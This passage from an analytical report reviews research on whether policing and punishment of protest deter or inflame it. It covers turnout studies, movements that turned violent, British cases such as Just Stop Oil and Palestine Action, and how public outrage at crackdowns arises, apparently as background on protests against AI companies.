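The older studies disagree about the shape of the curve as well as its direction. *The Effect of Repression on Protest* (Pilati, 2021) contrasts two proposals. The political scientist Ted Gurr argued in 1970 that coercion angers dissidents up to a threshold, after which fear takes over, so protest rises and then falls as repression increases. Gurr and Mark Lichbach later proposed the reverse, with the most protest at low and high levels of repression and the least in the middle.

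Some of the disagreement between studies comes from crude measurement. Many datasets record only whether repression happened on a given day, so they put a few arrests and a massacre in the same category. If protest rises with the severity of repression up to a point and then falls, a researcher whose cases are mostly mild will find that repression increases protest, and one whose cases are mostly brutal will find that it reduces protest. Researchers also measure protest differently, counting people, events or strikes over periods that range from the next day to the next year.

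The effect of repression is hard to measure because police respond most forcefully to protests that already look threatening. Consider a hypothetical movement that doubles every week, from 1,000 people to 2,000 to 4,000. The police first use tear gas in the third week, and 6,000 people come in the fourth. A researcher who compares those two weeks will conclude that tear gas increased turnout by half. But 8,000 people would have come without the gas, so it kept 2,000 away. The opposite error is also possible. If police arrest a strike wave's leaders at its peak, the wave will probably shrink the next month, as waves do after a peak, and the researcher will attribute the decline to the arrests.

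Nobody can count the protests that people called off because they expected the police to break them up. A government that foresees backfire may also hold back in the places where repression would have backfired, so those cases go unrecorded.

Researchers address this problem by looking at protest in the days after repression, accounting for how large the protest already was, and comparing each city only with itself at other times. These methods help, but police may act on information missing from the data, such as a report that a union will join tomorrow's march. Random assignment would solve the problem, but researchers cannot randomly choose which crowds the police attack.

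### Evidence from the streets

To measure repression more finely, Steinert-Threlkeld and his coauthors gathered 42.6 million tweets with location data from protest waves in Hong Kong, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and Venezuela between 2014 and 2017. They trained image-recognition software to find photographs of protests, score police and protester violence in each from 0 to 1, and count faces. They used the number of faces in a city's protest photographs each day as an index of turnout. This gave them 4,143 daily observations from 24 cities.

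They then estimated an equation of this form:

log(turnout today) = a × (police violence yesterday) − b × (police violence yesterday)² + other factors.

The paper estimates that turnout rises with the previous day's police violence up to a score of about 0.3, then falls. It puts turnout after a day at that level 137% higher than after a day without police violence. The estimates account for factors including the previous day's turnout, the age and sex of the people in the pictures, and fixed differences between cities.

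The evidence for the curve's shape is stronger than the evidence for its height. The shape held when the researchers removed automated accounts and duplicate pictures, but when they measured turnout by the number of people posting instead of the number of faces, the downward bend was too weak to be statistically significant. The coefficients in these and similar checks also imply increases smaller than 137%, mostly between 50% and 75%. The increase falls below 30% once the equation includes protest size on each of the previous 15 days. One would expect that drop if part of the apparent backfire was the momentum of protests that were already growing.

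The falling half of the curve also rests on few cases, since average police violence exceeded 0.3 on only 77 of the 1,467 city-days with a protest. The paper illustrates the rising half with Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 movement against economic inequality, which grew sharply after New York police arrested more than 700 marchers on the Brooklyn Bridge. It illustrates the falling half with Egypt in 2013, where protests against a military coup went on for six weeks despite early attempts to suppress them, until the army killed at least 1,000 people at two camps in one morning. Nobody can say where the peak lies for a particular movement within the wide range between mass arrest and massacre. The software could also score only what cameras captured, so the data omit punishments such as a prison sentence handed down 16 months after a protest.

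*The Backlash Effect of State Coercion* (Castro, 2024) examines each police tactic separately instead of ranking them all on one scale. Protests over a rise in transport fares spread across Chile in October 2019 and became a revolt against the government that lasted until the pandemic. Castro matched 3,318 protest events from the first 74 days with 2,305 acts of repression, by date and municipality, and tested whether more protests followed each tactic. The results depended on the length of the period she examined.

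| Tactic | Protests the next day | Protests after a week in which police used it repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | Slightly more | More, but the link is weaker than over three days |
| Tear gas and water cannon | No clear change | More |
| Beatings | More | Fewer |
| Rubber bullets | Little change | Fewer |

Beatings increased protest the next day but reduced it over a week, so careful researchers could report either backfire or deterrence from the same events, depending on when they checked. Castro attributes this to anger coming quickly and the sense of danger building as the beatings continue. She had also expected it to matter whether police targeted particular people, as with arrests and beatings, or whole crowds, as with tear gas and rubber bullets, but this mattered less than physical harm. The two tactics most likely to injure people reduced protest over a week, and the two milder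 ones did not.

Arrest is the usual response to AI protesters, so two limits of Castro's result for arrests matter here. Her records of repression came from legal complaints against the Chilean police and military, so her 258 arrests are ones that people contested as abusive. An orderly citation outside an office might not anger anyone. She also counted protests rather than protesters, so her data would show an increase if five gatherings of 20 people replaced one march of 10,000.

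Pilati studied quieter conflicts in Europe, using records of 60 disputes over austerity policies in 12 countries between 2008 and 2016. The records cover 2,555 actions by unions, parties, civic groups and other opponents. When the government's previous move had been repressive, she found no change in how likely opponents were to use most kinds of protest. They were 3.3 percentage points less likely to turn to confrontational acts such as occupations, and demonstrations led by political parties became 13 points less likely. Pilati suggests that parties soon stop demonstrating when it becomes unpleasant because they can fall back on parliament and elections.

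Greece, which had the most intense protests, was an exception. Opponents there were about 10 points more likely to protest after repression and 15 points more likely to strike, but about 10 points less likely to occupy buildings or use other confrontational tactics. The unions seem to have switched from a riskier tactic to a safer one. Whether repression in Greece appears to have deterred protest or backfired therefore depends on which tactics are counted.

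These results are less solid than the street-level data from Chile. Pilati's records contain only 43 acts of outright repression, alongside 232 threats and verbal attacks on protesters. Confrontational acts made up about one in 30 of all responses, so the estimated fall in confrontational acts is based on very few events. The Greek increases would also not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The lack of an effect elsewhere may mean that repression makes little difference in European democracies, or that 43 cases are too few to detect an effect.

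### What people say they would do

Surveys and experiments can measure the emotions that data on street protests leave out, but they record what people say they would do. People risk nothing by saying they would join a future blockade, but they may lose their jobs if they go. Findings about intentions are therefore better evidence about motives than about how many people will join the next protest.

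In 2013 a small sit-in against the redevelopment of Istanbul's Gezi Park grew into a national protest after police attacked the campers. In *Why Do People Join Backlash Protests?*, Aytaç, Schiumerini and Stokes (2018) used an experiment in Turkey to compare two explanations for this kind of growth. Police violence might give bystanders information that raises the expected benefit of joining, by showing that the government is worse than they thought or that the protest is likelier to win. Or it might simply outrage them. The results favored outrage. They suggest that information matters less in democracies, where people already know much about their government, and in polarized countries, where few people are ready to change sides. If they are right, how an arrest looks may matter more to a movement's recruitment than what people learn from it.

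Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, surveyed 1,375 people on the mailing list of Extinction Rebellion UK, a climate group known for blocking roads. They asked respondents about repression they had experienced or expected, and about their intentions to join lawful and rule-breaking protests. People who had experienced repression were more willing to join rule-breaking protests, partly because they were less afraid. Expecting repression had no direct link with either intention, but people who expected it tended to be angrier and more afraid. Anger was associated with greater willingness to join both kinds of protest, while fear was associated with less willingness to join rule-breaking ones. The paper concludes that repression mostly galvanized disruptive action among committed activists.

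The result for experienced repression could mean that arrest makes people bolder, or that bolder people are more likely to be arrested, although the researchers accounted for past activism. The survey also went to a mailing list, so it would have missed anyone who unsubscribed after a horrible night in a cell. The sample provides little evidence about prison, because only 1% had been to jail, compared with 13% who had been arrested and 34% who said the authorities had watched them.

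The median age was 63, and 44% of the respondents had retired. A retired person has no job to lose and often no children at home, so she can expect a smaller penalty from the same arrest than a 30-year-old teacher can. Harsh policing could therefore change who protests even when it doesn't change how many people do.

### Two British crackdowns

People cite two British campaigns, which met unusually severe responses within a year of each other, for opposite conclusions about whether repression reduces protest. Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests after courts gave its members long sentences, but thousands of people volunteered for arrest after the government banned Palestine Action.

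Just Stop Oil began in 2022 and demanded that the government approve no new oil and gas projects. Supporters blocked roads, disrupted sporting events and threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, one of the group's founders, to five years in prison and four others to four years each for conspiring to disrupt the M25, the motorway around London. In September, hours after a court jailed two supporters for throwing the soup, three others threw soup at two Van Goghs in the same gallery. The Court of Appeal reduced several sentences in March 2025, including Hallam's to four years. Later that month the group announced it would end direct action, and it held its last march in April.

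The sequence fits delayed deterrence, but it also fits the group's own explanation that it had won. The Labour Party, which had promised to issue no new licenses for oil and gas exploration, won the general election on July 4, 2024, two weeks before the judge sentenced Hallam. Because the group's main demand became government policy in the same month as its heaviest punishment, we cannot separate the two causes by timing. Leaders have an obvious reason to describe a retreat as a victory, but the group's explanation could still be true.

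Prison can also end a campaign without frightening anyone, because jailed organizers cannot recruit, train or plan as they did before. Criminologists call this incapacitation. It matters for policy because it lasts only until the organizers are released or replaced, and because it requires the state to jail the people who hold a group together. Members may also have been exhausted after three years of arrests and trials. Comparing the number of new volunteers before and after July 2024 would help to decide between these explanations, particularly alongside figures from a similar group whose members had not gone to prison. Even if a group ends, its members may not have stopped protesting, since they could take their skills to other campaigns.

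Palestine Action used more destructive methods, damaging property at sites connected with the arms trade to Israel, particularly those of the manufacturer Elbit Systems. In July 2025, after damage at a Royal Air Force base, the government banned it as a terrorist organization. Membership and support became crimes punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Supporters responded by sitting in public with placards reading "I oppose genocide, I support Palestine Action" and waiting for the police.

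By the end of July 2026, police had arrested more than 3,000 people and prosecutors had charged more than 1,200 of them, but no court had convicted anyone, according to Associated Press' *UK police arrests dozens at protest supporting banned group Palestine Action* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Fight over pro-Palestinian group ban heads to UK's highest court* (2026) reported that London police arrested more than 300 people on October 31. Defend Our Juries, which organizes the protests, put total arrests since the ban at about 4,200.

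The courts have disagreed about whether the ban is lawful. In February 2026 the High Court ruled in favor of Huda Ammori, a co-founder of the group, who had challenged the ban. The judges held that the home secretary had broken her own policy on banning groups and had unlawfully restricted freedom of expression and assembly, according to Global Sanctions' *UK Court of Appeal says decision to proscribe Palestine Action* (2026). In June the Court of Appeal overturned that decision and called the interference with free expression "justified and proportionate". The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal on November 4 and 5 and reserved its judgment, The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reported. It had not ruled by early December, so the ban remained in force.

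Ammori's lawyer told the justices that only three of Palestine Action's 385 actions in five years met the legal definition of terrorism. The government's lawyer replied that serious damage to property can be terrorism even when nobody intends to endanger life. He also said that people may still lawfully support Palestine and oppose Israel, according to Associated Press' *London police make arrests outside court hearing Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). The police arrested 27 people outside the court on the first day of the hearing.

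The 4,200 arrests are weak evidence of large-scale backfire because arrests are a poor measure of turnout. They depend on how many people the police choose to detain, and the same person can be counted more than once. The placard campaign's arrest count also started at zero because holding the sign was legal before July 2025, and nobody counted the people who did it then. The ban made holding the sign an offense and also gave people a reason to do it. Some of those arrested may care more about the right to hold a sign than about Palestine Action, and the war in Gaza gave many people a reason to protest regardless of the ban.

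The number of people holding placards also doesn't measure the conduct that the government banned the group to prevent. The ban may have deterred factory break-ins while drawing thousands of other people to sit in public squares. A fair test would compare the number of break-ins before and after July 2025 and account for the ordinary prosecutions under way at the same time. In June 2026, for example, a judge gave four members longer sentences than usual for a 2024 raid on an Elbit factory because he found a terrorism connection, according to AEJ UK's *Appeal court rules ban on Palestine Action is lawful* (2026).

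The cost-benefit account can explain why the two campaigns went in different directions. Just Stop Oil's organizers risked years in prison for actions that took planning and nerve. Most people who hold a Palestine Action placard need no training, and AEJ UK reported that the charge they usually face carries a maximum of six months. Many of those arrested are pensioners, for whom a criminal record does less harm. The legal dispute lowers the expected penalty further. Keenan and Smith (2026), in *Proscription, Proportion, and Palestine Action*, point out that the hundreds of pending charges will fall away if the ban was unlawful, and until June 2026 the latest ruling was that the ban was unlawful.

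But the campaigns also differed in cause, tactics, public attention and how the government responded to their demands. Any of these differences could have produced the contrast on its own, and two cases are too few to separate them. A Supreme Court ruling may provide a better test. If the court upholds the ban, courts can try the people who held placards, and any prison sentences will make the penalty much more certain than it has been. If the protests then shrink while the war and the organizers' plans stay much the same, that will be better evidence of deterrence than the end of Just Stop Oil. If as many people keep coming after the first sentences, the ban's defenders will find it harder to argue that the protesters came only because they expected to be acquitted.

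## Whether repression pushes activists towards violence

Repression can reduce protest and still increase violence, if a few of the people who stop marching turn to arson instead. Turnout figures would not show that increase, so researchers have counted attacks separately from protests to see whether attacks became more or less common after the authorities got tougher. Most of this research covers conflicts much bloodier than any dispute over technology.

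Salman, Marsden and Lewis (2025), in *Social Movement Theory Perspectives on Group Mobilisation, Radicalisation, and Violent Extremism*, reviewed 206 documents for CREST, a British research center that the Home Office funds. They conclude that repressive policing tends to increase violence, and they give this finding their top grade for strength of evidence. They rate the effect of new laws and prosecutions as mixed, on moderate evidence. The grades reflect the amount and quality of the research, not the size of an effect, and the reviewers warn against reading them as proof of cause. They count arrests of protesters as policing and arrests of leaders as criminal justice, so an organizer who is arrested for blocking a door and then prosecuted falls into both categories. Many of the studies also count both burning a warehouse and killing someone as violence, although many people who could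 do the first would be horrified by the second.

### Why some activists might switch

When a government raises the penalty for blocking a door, other tactics look more attractive by comparison. *Deterrence or Escalation?* (Lichbach, 1987) models this idea with an opposition group that chooses rationally between peaceful and violent methods. The model predicts that heavier repression of peaceful protest will reduce peaceful protest and increase violence.

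Suppose ten campaigners want to stop a company's project. Each values a sit-in at 20 points and arson at 30, because arson costs the company more. Eight of them would feel 50 points of guilt about arson, and the other two would feel only 2. The expected penalty is 5 points for a sit-in and 25 for arson. The table shows what each choice is worth after subtracting guilt and penalties, with staying at home worth zero.

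| | Sit-in | Arson, for the eight | Arson, for the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 15 | −45 | 3 |
| Penalty for a sit-in rises to 25 | −5 | −45 | 3 |
| Penalty for arson then rises to 45 | −5 | −65 | −17 |

In a hypothetical town, ten activists hold an illegal sit-in. When the law begins to punish sit-ins and arson equally, eight go home and two turn to arson. The number of people breaking the law falls by 80%, but the town has arson for the first time.

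Supporters of firm enforcement could point to the last row, which shows that if the penalty for arson is high enough, raising the penalty for sit-ins sends everyone home. The danger comes from narrowing the gap between the two penalties while someone still finds violence worthwhile. That gap is wide in San Francisco, where Kaufmyn faced at most a year in jail for her blockade, while the man accused of attacking Altman's home is charged with attempted murder. Fortgang's model act would narrow it by making some nonviolent disruption a felony.

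Lichbach also predicts that whether repression raises or lowers total dissent depends on what the government offers the group at the same time. In the example, if the city started holding public hearings that the campaigners valued at 8 points, the two would-be arsonists would attend them, since arson is worth only 3. He also expects consistent policies to reduce dissent and inconsistent ones to increase it. A city that jails blockaders in June and offers them a meeting in July, after a fire, unintentionally teaches them that arson works better than blockades.

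Most blockaders would never consider arson, so the prediction concerns a small minority. Moore (1998), in *Repression and Dissent*, tested it by following the sequence of events instead of using yearly totals of protests and arrests. As the theory predicted, dissidents switched to violent methods when peaceful ones were repressed, and to peaceful methods when violent ones were repressed. The second finding supports the case for concentrating policing on violence, because it suggests that some of the people deterred will return to peaceful protest.

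START (2012), a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, rated the evidence for harshly deterring violent groups as mixed, with more findings against the approach than for it. It judged that coercion mostly increases violence or makes groups change tactics, and that perhaps only autocracies can silence opponents completely.

Officials can also anticipate that activists will switch to violence. *Protest, Deterrence and Escalation* (2009) criticizes models like Lichbach's for letting only one side choose strategically. As with backfire, governments may hold back where they fear that repression would lead to violence, so past cases can make repression look less risky than it is.

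### How a faction goes underground

Donatella della Porta, an Italian sociologist, described a slower process in the left-wing movements of Italy and West Germany from the 1960s onwards. Friendships, rivalries and fears drew militants towards violence over several years, rather than a comparison of the risks of different tactics. Few of them intended it at the start.

The move towards violence starts with harsh policing, which persuades activists that the state is an enemy and makes fighting the police look like self-defense. In June 1967 a West Berlin policeman shot dead Benno Ohnesorg, a student at a demonstration against the Shah of Iran. One of the armed groups that formed later, the Movement of the Second of June, named itself after the date. Then, as a wave of protest declines, its organizations compete for a shrinking pool of committed people, and the group that stands up to the police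 at marches can seem the most serious. Moderates drift away to parties, jobs and families, so fewer people are left to argue against the militants, some of whom eventually split off.

The splinter group then has to hide. Its members need false names and money, and they cut off old friends who might be under surveillance. Soon they hear hardly any opinions but their own, and they lose their sense of what their supporters will accept. In 1979 the Red Brigades, an Italian armed group that claimed to fight for the working class, murdered Guido Rossa, a factory worker and trade unionist in Genoa who had reported one of their sympathizers. Workers turned out in huge numbers for his funeral.

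A study of 16 clandestine left-wing groups in Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States found that activists went underground when repression increased at the peak of a wave of protest, according to Salman and colleagues. Emergency laws, mass arrests, infiltration and severe prison conditions made them feel personally threatened. Ideology and personal ties also mattered, which may help to explain why most students who faced the same police did not go underground.

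If isolation keeps a small group violent, contact with lawful activists might draw its members out. The review cites research on former militants whose old comrades supported them politically and emotionally as defendants, which helped them give up violence without giving up their cause. The Italian state offered a different way out by granting leniency to Red Brigades members whose information led to the capture of others.

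Repression can also push people into violence quickly, without any contest between factions. On Bloody Sunday, in January 1972, British soldiers shot unarmed civil rights marchers in Northern Ireland, killing 14. Salman and colleagues quote an interview with one man who concluded that peaceful resistance was finished and joined the Provisional IRA, the main armed group fighting British rule, a month later.

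### Northern Ireland and Israel

*The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examines six British measures between 1969 and 1992. It uses a hazard model, which estimates the risk of a new attack at a given moment. For example, if attacks came every three days before a measure and every five days after it, the risk fell. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary, three measures seem to have raised the risk, one lowered it and two had no apparent effect.

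| British measure | Risk of new attacks afterwards |
|---|---|
| Curfew and house searches in the Falls area of Belfast, 1970 | No clear change |
| Internment of nearly 2,000 suspects without trial, from 1971 | Higher |
| Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops, 1972 | Lower |
| Treating jailed militants as ordinary criminals and making local police responsible for security, from 1976 | Higher |
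| Ambush that killed eight IRA members at Loughall, 1987 | No clear change |
| Killing of three IRA members in Gibraltar, 1988 | Higher |

Operation Motorman, the one success, is hard to copy. Troops retook neighborhoods where the IRA had moved freely behind barricades, so they removed its bases as well as raising the risk of capture. The operation also came in the deadliest year of the conflict, and attacks might have fallen from that peak anyway.

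The 1976 policy is a more surprising failure, because it involved no new violence. The government denied new prisoners the special status that jailed militants had enjoyed. The prison protests that followed led to the hunger strikes of 1981, in which ten men died. The anger was partly about losing a privilege, which protesters who never had one would not feel, so the case is limited evidence that ordinary criminal treatment provokes political offenders. A hazard model's estimate of a measure's effect also includes the effects of whatever else changed at the same time, a serious weakness for a policy that lasted for years.

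Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, asked whether governments can reduce attacks by rewarding peace as well as by punishing violence. In their account, a person prefers attacking to abstaining when

p × U(y − F) + (1 − p) × U(y) > q × U(x + G) + (1 − q) × U(x).

The left side is the expected value of an attack, where y is the benefit to the attacker and the cause, F is the penalty and p is the chance of suffering it. The right side is the expected value of abstaining, where x is life as it is, G is a reward for staying peaceful and q is the chance that the government delivers it. U is the value of each outcome to the person. Deterrence changes only p and F, which matter little to someone prepared to die. The researchers argue that if life as it is were good enough to prevent attacks, there would have been none to begin with.

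To test this, they ran 243,448 Reuters articles through software that picked out Israeli government actions, and research assistants corrected its many errors. This produced 6,070 actions from June 1987 to the end of 2004, which the researchers rated on a seven-point scale from full concessions to deadly force. They then compared each month's actions towards Palestinians with the number of Palestinian attacks the next month, using a database of 1,208 attacks and adjusting for attacks in the previous four months. The results differed between the first intifada (Palestinian uprising), the quieter years after the Oslo peace accords, and the second intifada.

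| Period | Repressive acts a month | Conciliatory acts a month | Attacks after more repression | Attacks after more conciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First intifada, 1987–93 | 14 | 4 | No clear change | Rose, then fell beyond about 7 acts |
| Oslo years, 1993–2000 | 13 | 10 | No clear change | Rose, then fell beyond about 12 acts |
| Second intifada, 2000–04 | 30 | 8 | Rose | Fell |

Repression did not reduce attacks in any period. In the second intifada, the coefficients imply that ten extra repressive acts in a month were associated with about 23% more attacks the following month, and five extra conciliatory acts with about 24% fewer.

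The case for conciliation is weaker in the earlier periods than the paper's conclusion suggests. The average month of the first intifada had four conciliatory acts, well short of the turning point. By the same calculation, attacks fell below the level expected with no conciliation only above about 15 acts a month. In the Oslo years the threshold was about 25, and the busiest month recorded had 27. A government that made a few gestures and stopped would therefore have faced more attacks than one that made none. The researchers think this may be because a few gestures made Palestinians doubt Israel's sincerity and encouraged armed groups to push for more.

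Alimi and Maney (2022), in *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence*, repeated part of the analysis with declassified Israeli security records and found no support for the conciliation effect. They argue that states publicize their concessions and hide their repression, so news reports distort the ratio of the two. Their records cover only 1987 to 1992, so they do not test the second intifada, where the original result was clearest.

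Selective repression, aimed at the people responsible for an act, ought to provoke less anger than indiscriminate repression. In the second intifada, attacks rose after repression of Palestinians in general, with no clear rise after repression of suspects. In the Oslo years, however, repression of suspects preceded more attacks. Dugan and Chenoweth also cite research finding that Israel's demolition of suicide attackers' family homes reduced later suicide attacks, while precautionary demolitions sharply increased them. But they also cite a finding that indiscriminate Russian violence in Chechnya cut insurgent attacks by about 24% over three months. Selective repression therefore seems to work better in some conflicts, but not in all.

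### Blockades of abortion clinics

Protest at American abortion clinics is a closer comparison for protest against companies. The targets were private premises with staff trying to get to work, and the protesters thought they were preventing mass killing. In the 1970s and 1980s, arson, bombings and assaults began to occur alongside peaceful protest and blockades, and in 1993 a gunman murdered a doctor. Congress responded in 1994 with the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act, which made it a federal crime to obstruct, threaten or injure people using or working at a clinic. The act punishes violence far more severely than nonviolent obstruction, as the substitution argument recommends. A first offense of purely nonviolent obstruction carries at most six months in prison.

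In a 2007 study, the criminologists William Pridemore and Joshua Freilich tested whether protective laws reduced or increased crimes against clinics. They compared clinics' own reports of victimization in states with stronger and weaker laws, and found no effect in either direction for any type of crime. Salman and colleagues report that Pridemore and Freilich concluded such laws "may have little practical effect" beyond their symbolic value.

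That comparison could miss a real deterrent effect if states pass protective laws because their clinics are already under attack, as they may. It also cannot measure the effect of the FACE Act, which applies in every state.

Bartholomew (2012), in *The Utility of Deterrence-Based Sanctions in the Prevention of Violence*, followed individual incidents from 1975 to 2008 and found more evidence of backlash. Harassment and vandalism increased after states passed laws against minor offenses, while other state laws had no effect. Minor and major crimes increased after the FACE Act.

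However, incident records can also grow because people report more. The Feminist Majority Foundation's *1995 National Clinic Violence Survey Report* found that the share of clinics reporting FACE violations to federal officials had risen from 16.5% to one in five. Better reporting is a more plausible explanation for a rise in threats and vandalism than for a rise in bombings, which are hard to overlook. The effect of a single national law is also difficult to separate from that of other events in 1994. Mass blockades became rare after the act, and seven of the eight murders that Bartholomew counts came after it. This supports the substitution argument only if the killers would otherwise have joined blockades, which a count of incidents cannot show.

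Frustration with the failure of peaceful protest, rather than punishment, may have driven activists to violence. Freilich and Pridemore (2007), in *Politics, Culture, and Political Crime*, found that some crimes against clinics were more likely in states where the movement had failed to reduce abortions. This finding would support Veilleux-Lepage's view that violence grows where people think nobody will listen, although states with more abortions may simply have more clinics to attack.

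### The Earth Liberation Front and animal-rights militants

Members of the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front, two loosely organized international networks, burned and vandalized property they associated with harm to nature or animals. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* counts more than 189 attacks and no deaths over three decades. A 1998 attack on a Colorado ski resort caused $12 million in damage.

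The companies that suffered these attacks helped shape the response. According to The Intercept (2019), the fur and biomedical industries spent years lobbying the Justice Department and legislators to pursue the activists, and took advantage of the attacks of September 11, 2001 to push for new laws. They complained about demonstrations as well as property damage. The FBI's Operation Backfire then pursued the arsonists from 2004 to 2008. HSToday credits the crackdown with significantly reducing this kind of militancy in the United States until a new generation appeared in the 2010s.

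Statistical tests of the laws themselves gave conflicting results. In *Counterterrorism and Radical Eco-Groups* (2014), the criminologist Jennifer Carson examined four federal acts, from a clause on driving spikes into trees to the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act. Her earlier dissertation, *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, used two methods. When she counted crimes over time, they became more frequent after the legislation, but when she used a hazard model like the one for Northern Ireland, the risk of a new attack fell.

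A law can lead to more attacks in total but longer gaps between them. Suppose activists attack one target a month, or 12 a year, and after a new law they strike on only four nights a year but hit four targets each time. The yearly total rises to 16, while the gap between nights of attack grows from one month to three. Whether the law worked then depends on whether one cares about damage or about how often the police have to respond. Carson concluded that these activists respond to harsher consequences, provided that legislation imposes them.

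The campaign by Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) against an animal-testing company shows the order of events more clearly. The group began in Britain and spread abroad, and combined lawful marches with an underground wing that used sabotage and arson. According to Salman and colleagues, militants kept using violence because it worked, frightening businesses and attracting news coverage. Heavy repression came afterwards, so it did not start the violence. The authorities arrested organizers and advised targeted businesses on protecting themselves, which, together with falling public support, broke up the campaign and may well have ended the violence.

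The repression of SHAC also had drawbacks. The arrests that damaged the group most were of the more moderate organizers who had guided the campaign. The reviewers cite research that found new laws deterred activists who had done nothing violent, because the laws criminalized previously lawful acts and left fewer safe ways to protest. A study of a radical animal-liberation magazine found that direct action increased when its writers paid more attention to prisoners. After the authorities labeled SHAC a terrorist group, the writers discussed nonviolent tactics more and direct action declined.

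The clinic and environmental cases may have turned out differently partly because the state punished different conduct. Operation Backfire targeted people for setting fires, whereas the FACE Act also increased the penalties for sitting in a doorway. Moore found that dissidents move away from whichever method the state punishes, which would predict better results from Operation Backfire. The environmental groups were also small, though, and a few dozen convictions can cripple a small network but not a national movement.

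### Movements that stayed peaceful

The main objection to this evidence is that researchers studied most of these cases because people had planted bombs or set fires. If ten of 200 harshly policed movements and five of 100 gently policed ones produced a violent group, the rate would be 5% in both. But a historian who studied only the 15 violent movements would find that two-thirds had been harshly policed, and might conclude that harsh policing drove them to violence. Salman and colleagues admit that most of the research they reviewed focuses on the causes of violence and may miss what keeps movements peaceful.

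Some studies include both movements that turned violent and movements that didn't, which weakens the objection that the link between repression and violence comes only from picking violent cases. An analysis of 189 mass campaigns from 1948 to 2006 found that repression made a turn to terrorism more likely, as did the length of a campaign. A study of protests across Africa over 25 years found that recent repression predicted which events would become violent. Spontaneous gatherings were more at risk than organized ones, which suggests that leaders who can maintain discipline help prevent violence. These comparisons still don't account for the fact that governments repress hardest where they already expect trouble.

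The large datasets are also biased. Many of their cases come from poorer countries with insurgencies, and one that several of the studies use includes only movements that at some point had sweeping aims, such as overthrowing a regime. A review of conflicts within 71 countries found that mild and moderate repression increased opposition activity and that only severe violence suppressed it. Salman and colleagues doubt that such results fully apply to wealthy democracies, where the usual punishment is a fine or a short sentence.

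Other findings count against the idea that repressed movements naturally become violent. A study of 1,124 organizations worldwide found that more changed from violence to nonviolence than the reverse. Movements with many rival organizations were more likely to take up violence, as della Porta's account predicts, but individual organizations that fragmented tended to turn to peaceful methods. In Catalonia's campaign for independence from Spain, local networks took over from the large organizations and used more direct but nonviolent action, which united the movement and prevented escalation. Just Stop Oil ended with a march, even though its organizers had been sentenced to years in prison.

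Peaceful endings like that one cannot rule out a small effect, because political violence is so rare. Suppose heavy sentences doubled the share of protest groups that produce an arsonist, from one in 100 to two in 100. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need to follow about 2,300 groups that received heavy sentences and 2,300 that did not.

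## How the public judges disruption and the force used against it

Harsh policing enlarges a movement only if it angers people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Most of them are not there when it happens, and they decide who was in the wrong from a video or a report. Many people who see this coverage will never join a protest, but they vote, serve on juries and work for the companies that protesters target, so their judgment can help or hurt a movement even if turnout doesn't change.

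### Why some crackdowns cause outrage

In 1930, followers of Mohandas Gandhi marched towards a salt works at Dharasana, in British India, and police beat them with steel-covered batons. The marchers did not raise their arms to protect themselves. Thomas Weber, who later studied the campaign, found that their passivity infuriated some officers, who hit them harder. This contradicted the theory of Richard Gregg, an American admirer of Gandhi, that such restraint would shame the attackers, an effect he called "moral jiu-jitsu". But Martin (2015), in *From Political Jiu-jitsu to the Backfire Dynamic*, concludes that the American journalist Webb Miller's reports of the beatings undermined support for British rule in Britain and other Western countries.

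Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist, argues that repression backfires only if many people see it as unjust and news of it reaches an audience inclined to care.

Massacres in East Timor, which Indonesia had invaded in 1975, show how much news coverage matters. In November 1991, Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession in Dili, the capital. An independent inquiry counted 271 dead. Earlier massacres in East Timor had been just as serious but attracted little attention abroad. Western journalists witnessed this one, and the filmmaker Max Stahl hid his footage in the cemetery until a friend could take it out of the country. Solidarity groups then grew in several countries, and members of the US Congress tried to cut off military aid to Indonesia.

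News of repression is not enough to cause a backlash if the audience approves of what happened. In 1965 and 1966, Indonesia's army and its allies killed hundreds of thousands of people, mainly communists. The American and Australian governments raised little objection because they welcomed the defeat of communism.

Repression can backfire even when the authorities use no violence. *Repression, backfire, and the theory of transformative events* (Hess and Martin, 2006) describes the 1972 arrest of John Richardson, an American doctor who treated cancer patients with laetrile. The arrest led to huge growth in the movement for alternative cancer therapies. A clinical trial later found that laetrile did not work, so repression can win support even for a movement that is mistaken.

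Authorities can try to prevent outrage by hiding what they did or changing how people see it. Martin lists five methods, and the British and Indonesian governments used all of them.

| Method | Dharasana, 1930 | Dili, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover-up | Tried to block Miller's reports | Cut electronic communications out of East Timor |
| Devaluing the target | Denigrated the marchers | A general called the protesters "scum" and "delinquents" |
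| Reinterpretation | Said the marchers were faking injuries | Reported 19 deaths, then 50, and said the protesters were armed |
| Official channels | Offered a conference that promised more than it delivered | Held inquiries that led to short sentences for a few people |
| Intimidation and rewards | Imprisoned many independence activists | Troops beat and killed independence supporters |

The methods failed in both places, which is why historians know so much about them. A successful cover-up leaves little evidence. This also makes Martin's account hard to test, because he can attribute any lack of outrage to one of the five methods. Hess and Martin say they wanted to explore the idea through case studies, and they did not compare a large set of crackdowns that backfired with a set that did not. The list of methods is useful for analyzing a particular event but cannot predict how often repression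 will backfire.

The list also puts fair trials in the same category as sham ones. Martin accepts that some courts deliver justice but argues that even good courts dampen outrage because they are slow and technical. Kaufmyn's slow and little-noticed trial fits. Her age and career, however, make outrage more likely. Martin notes that outrage is greater when the public respects the person who suffers, and it is harder to make people despise a retired teacher than a young man in a mask.

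### Repression designed to avoid outrage

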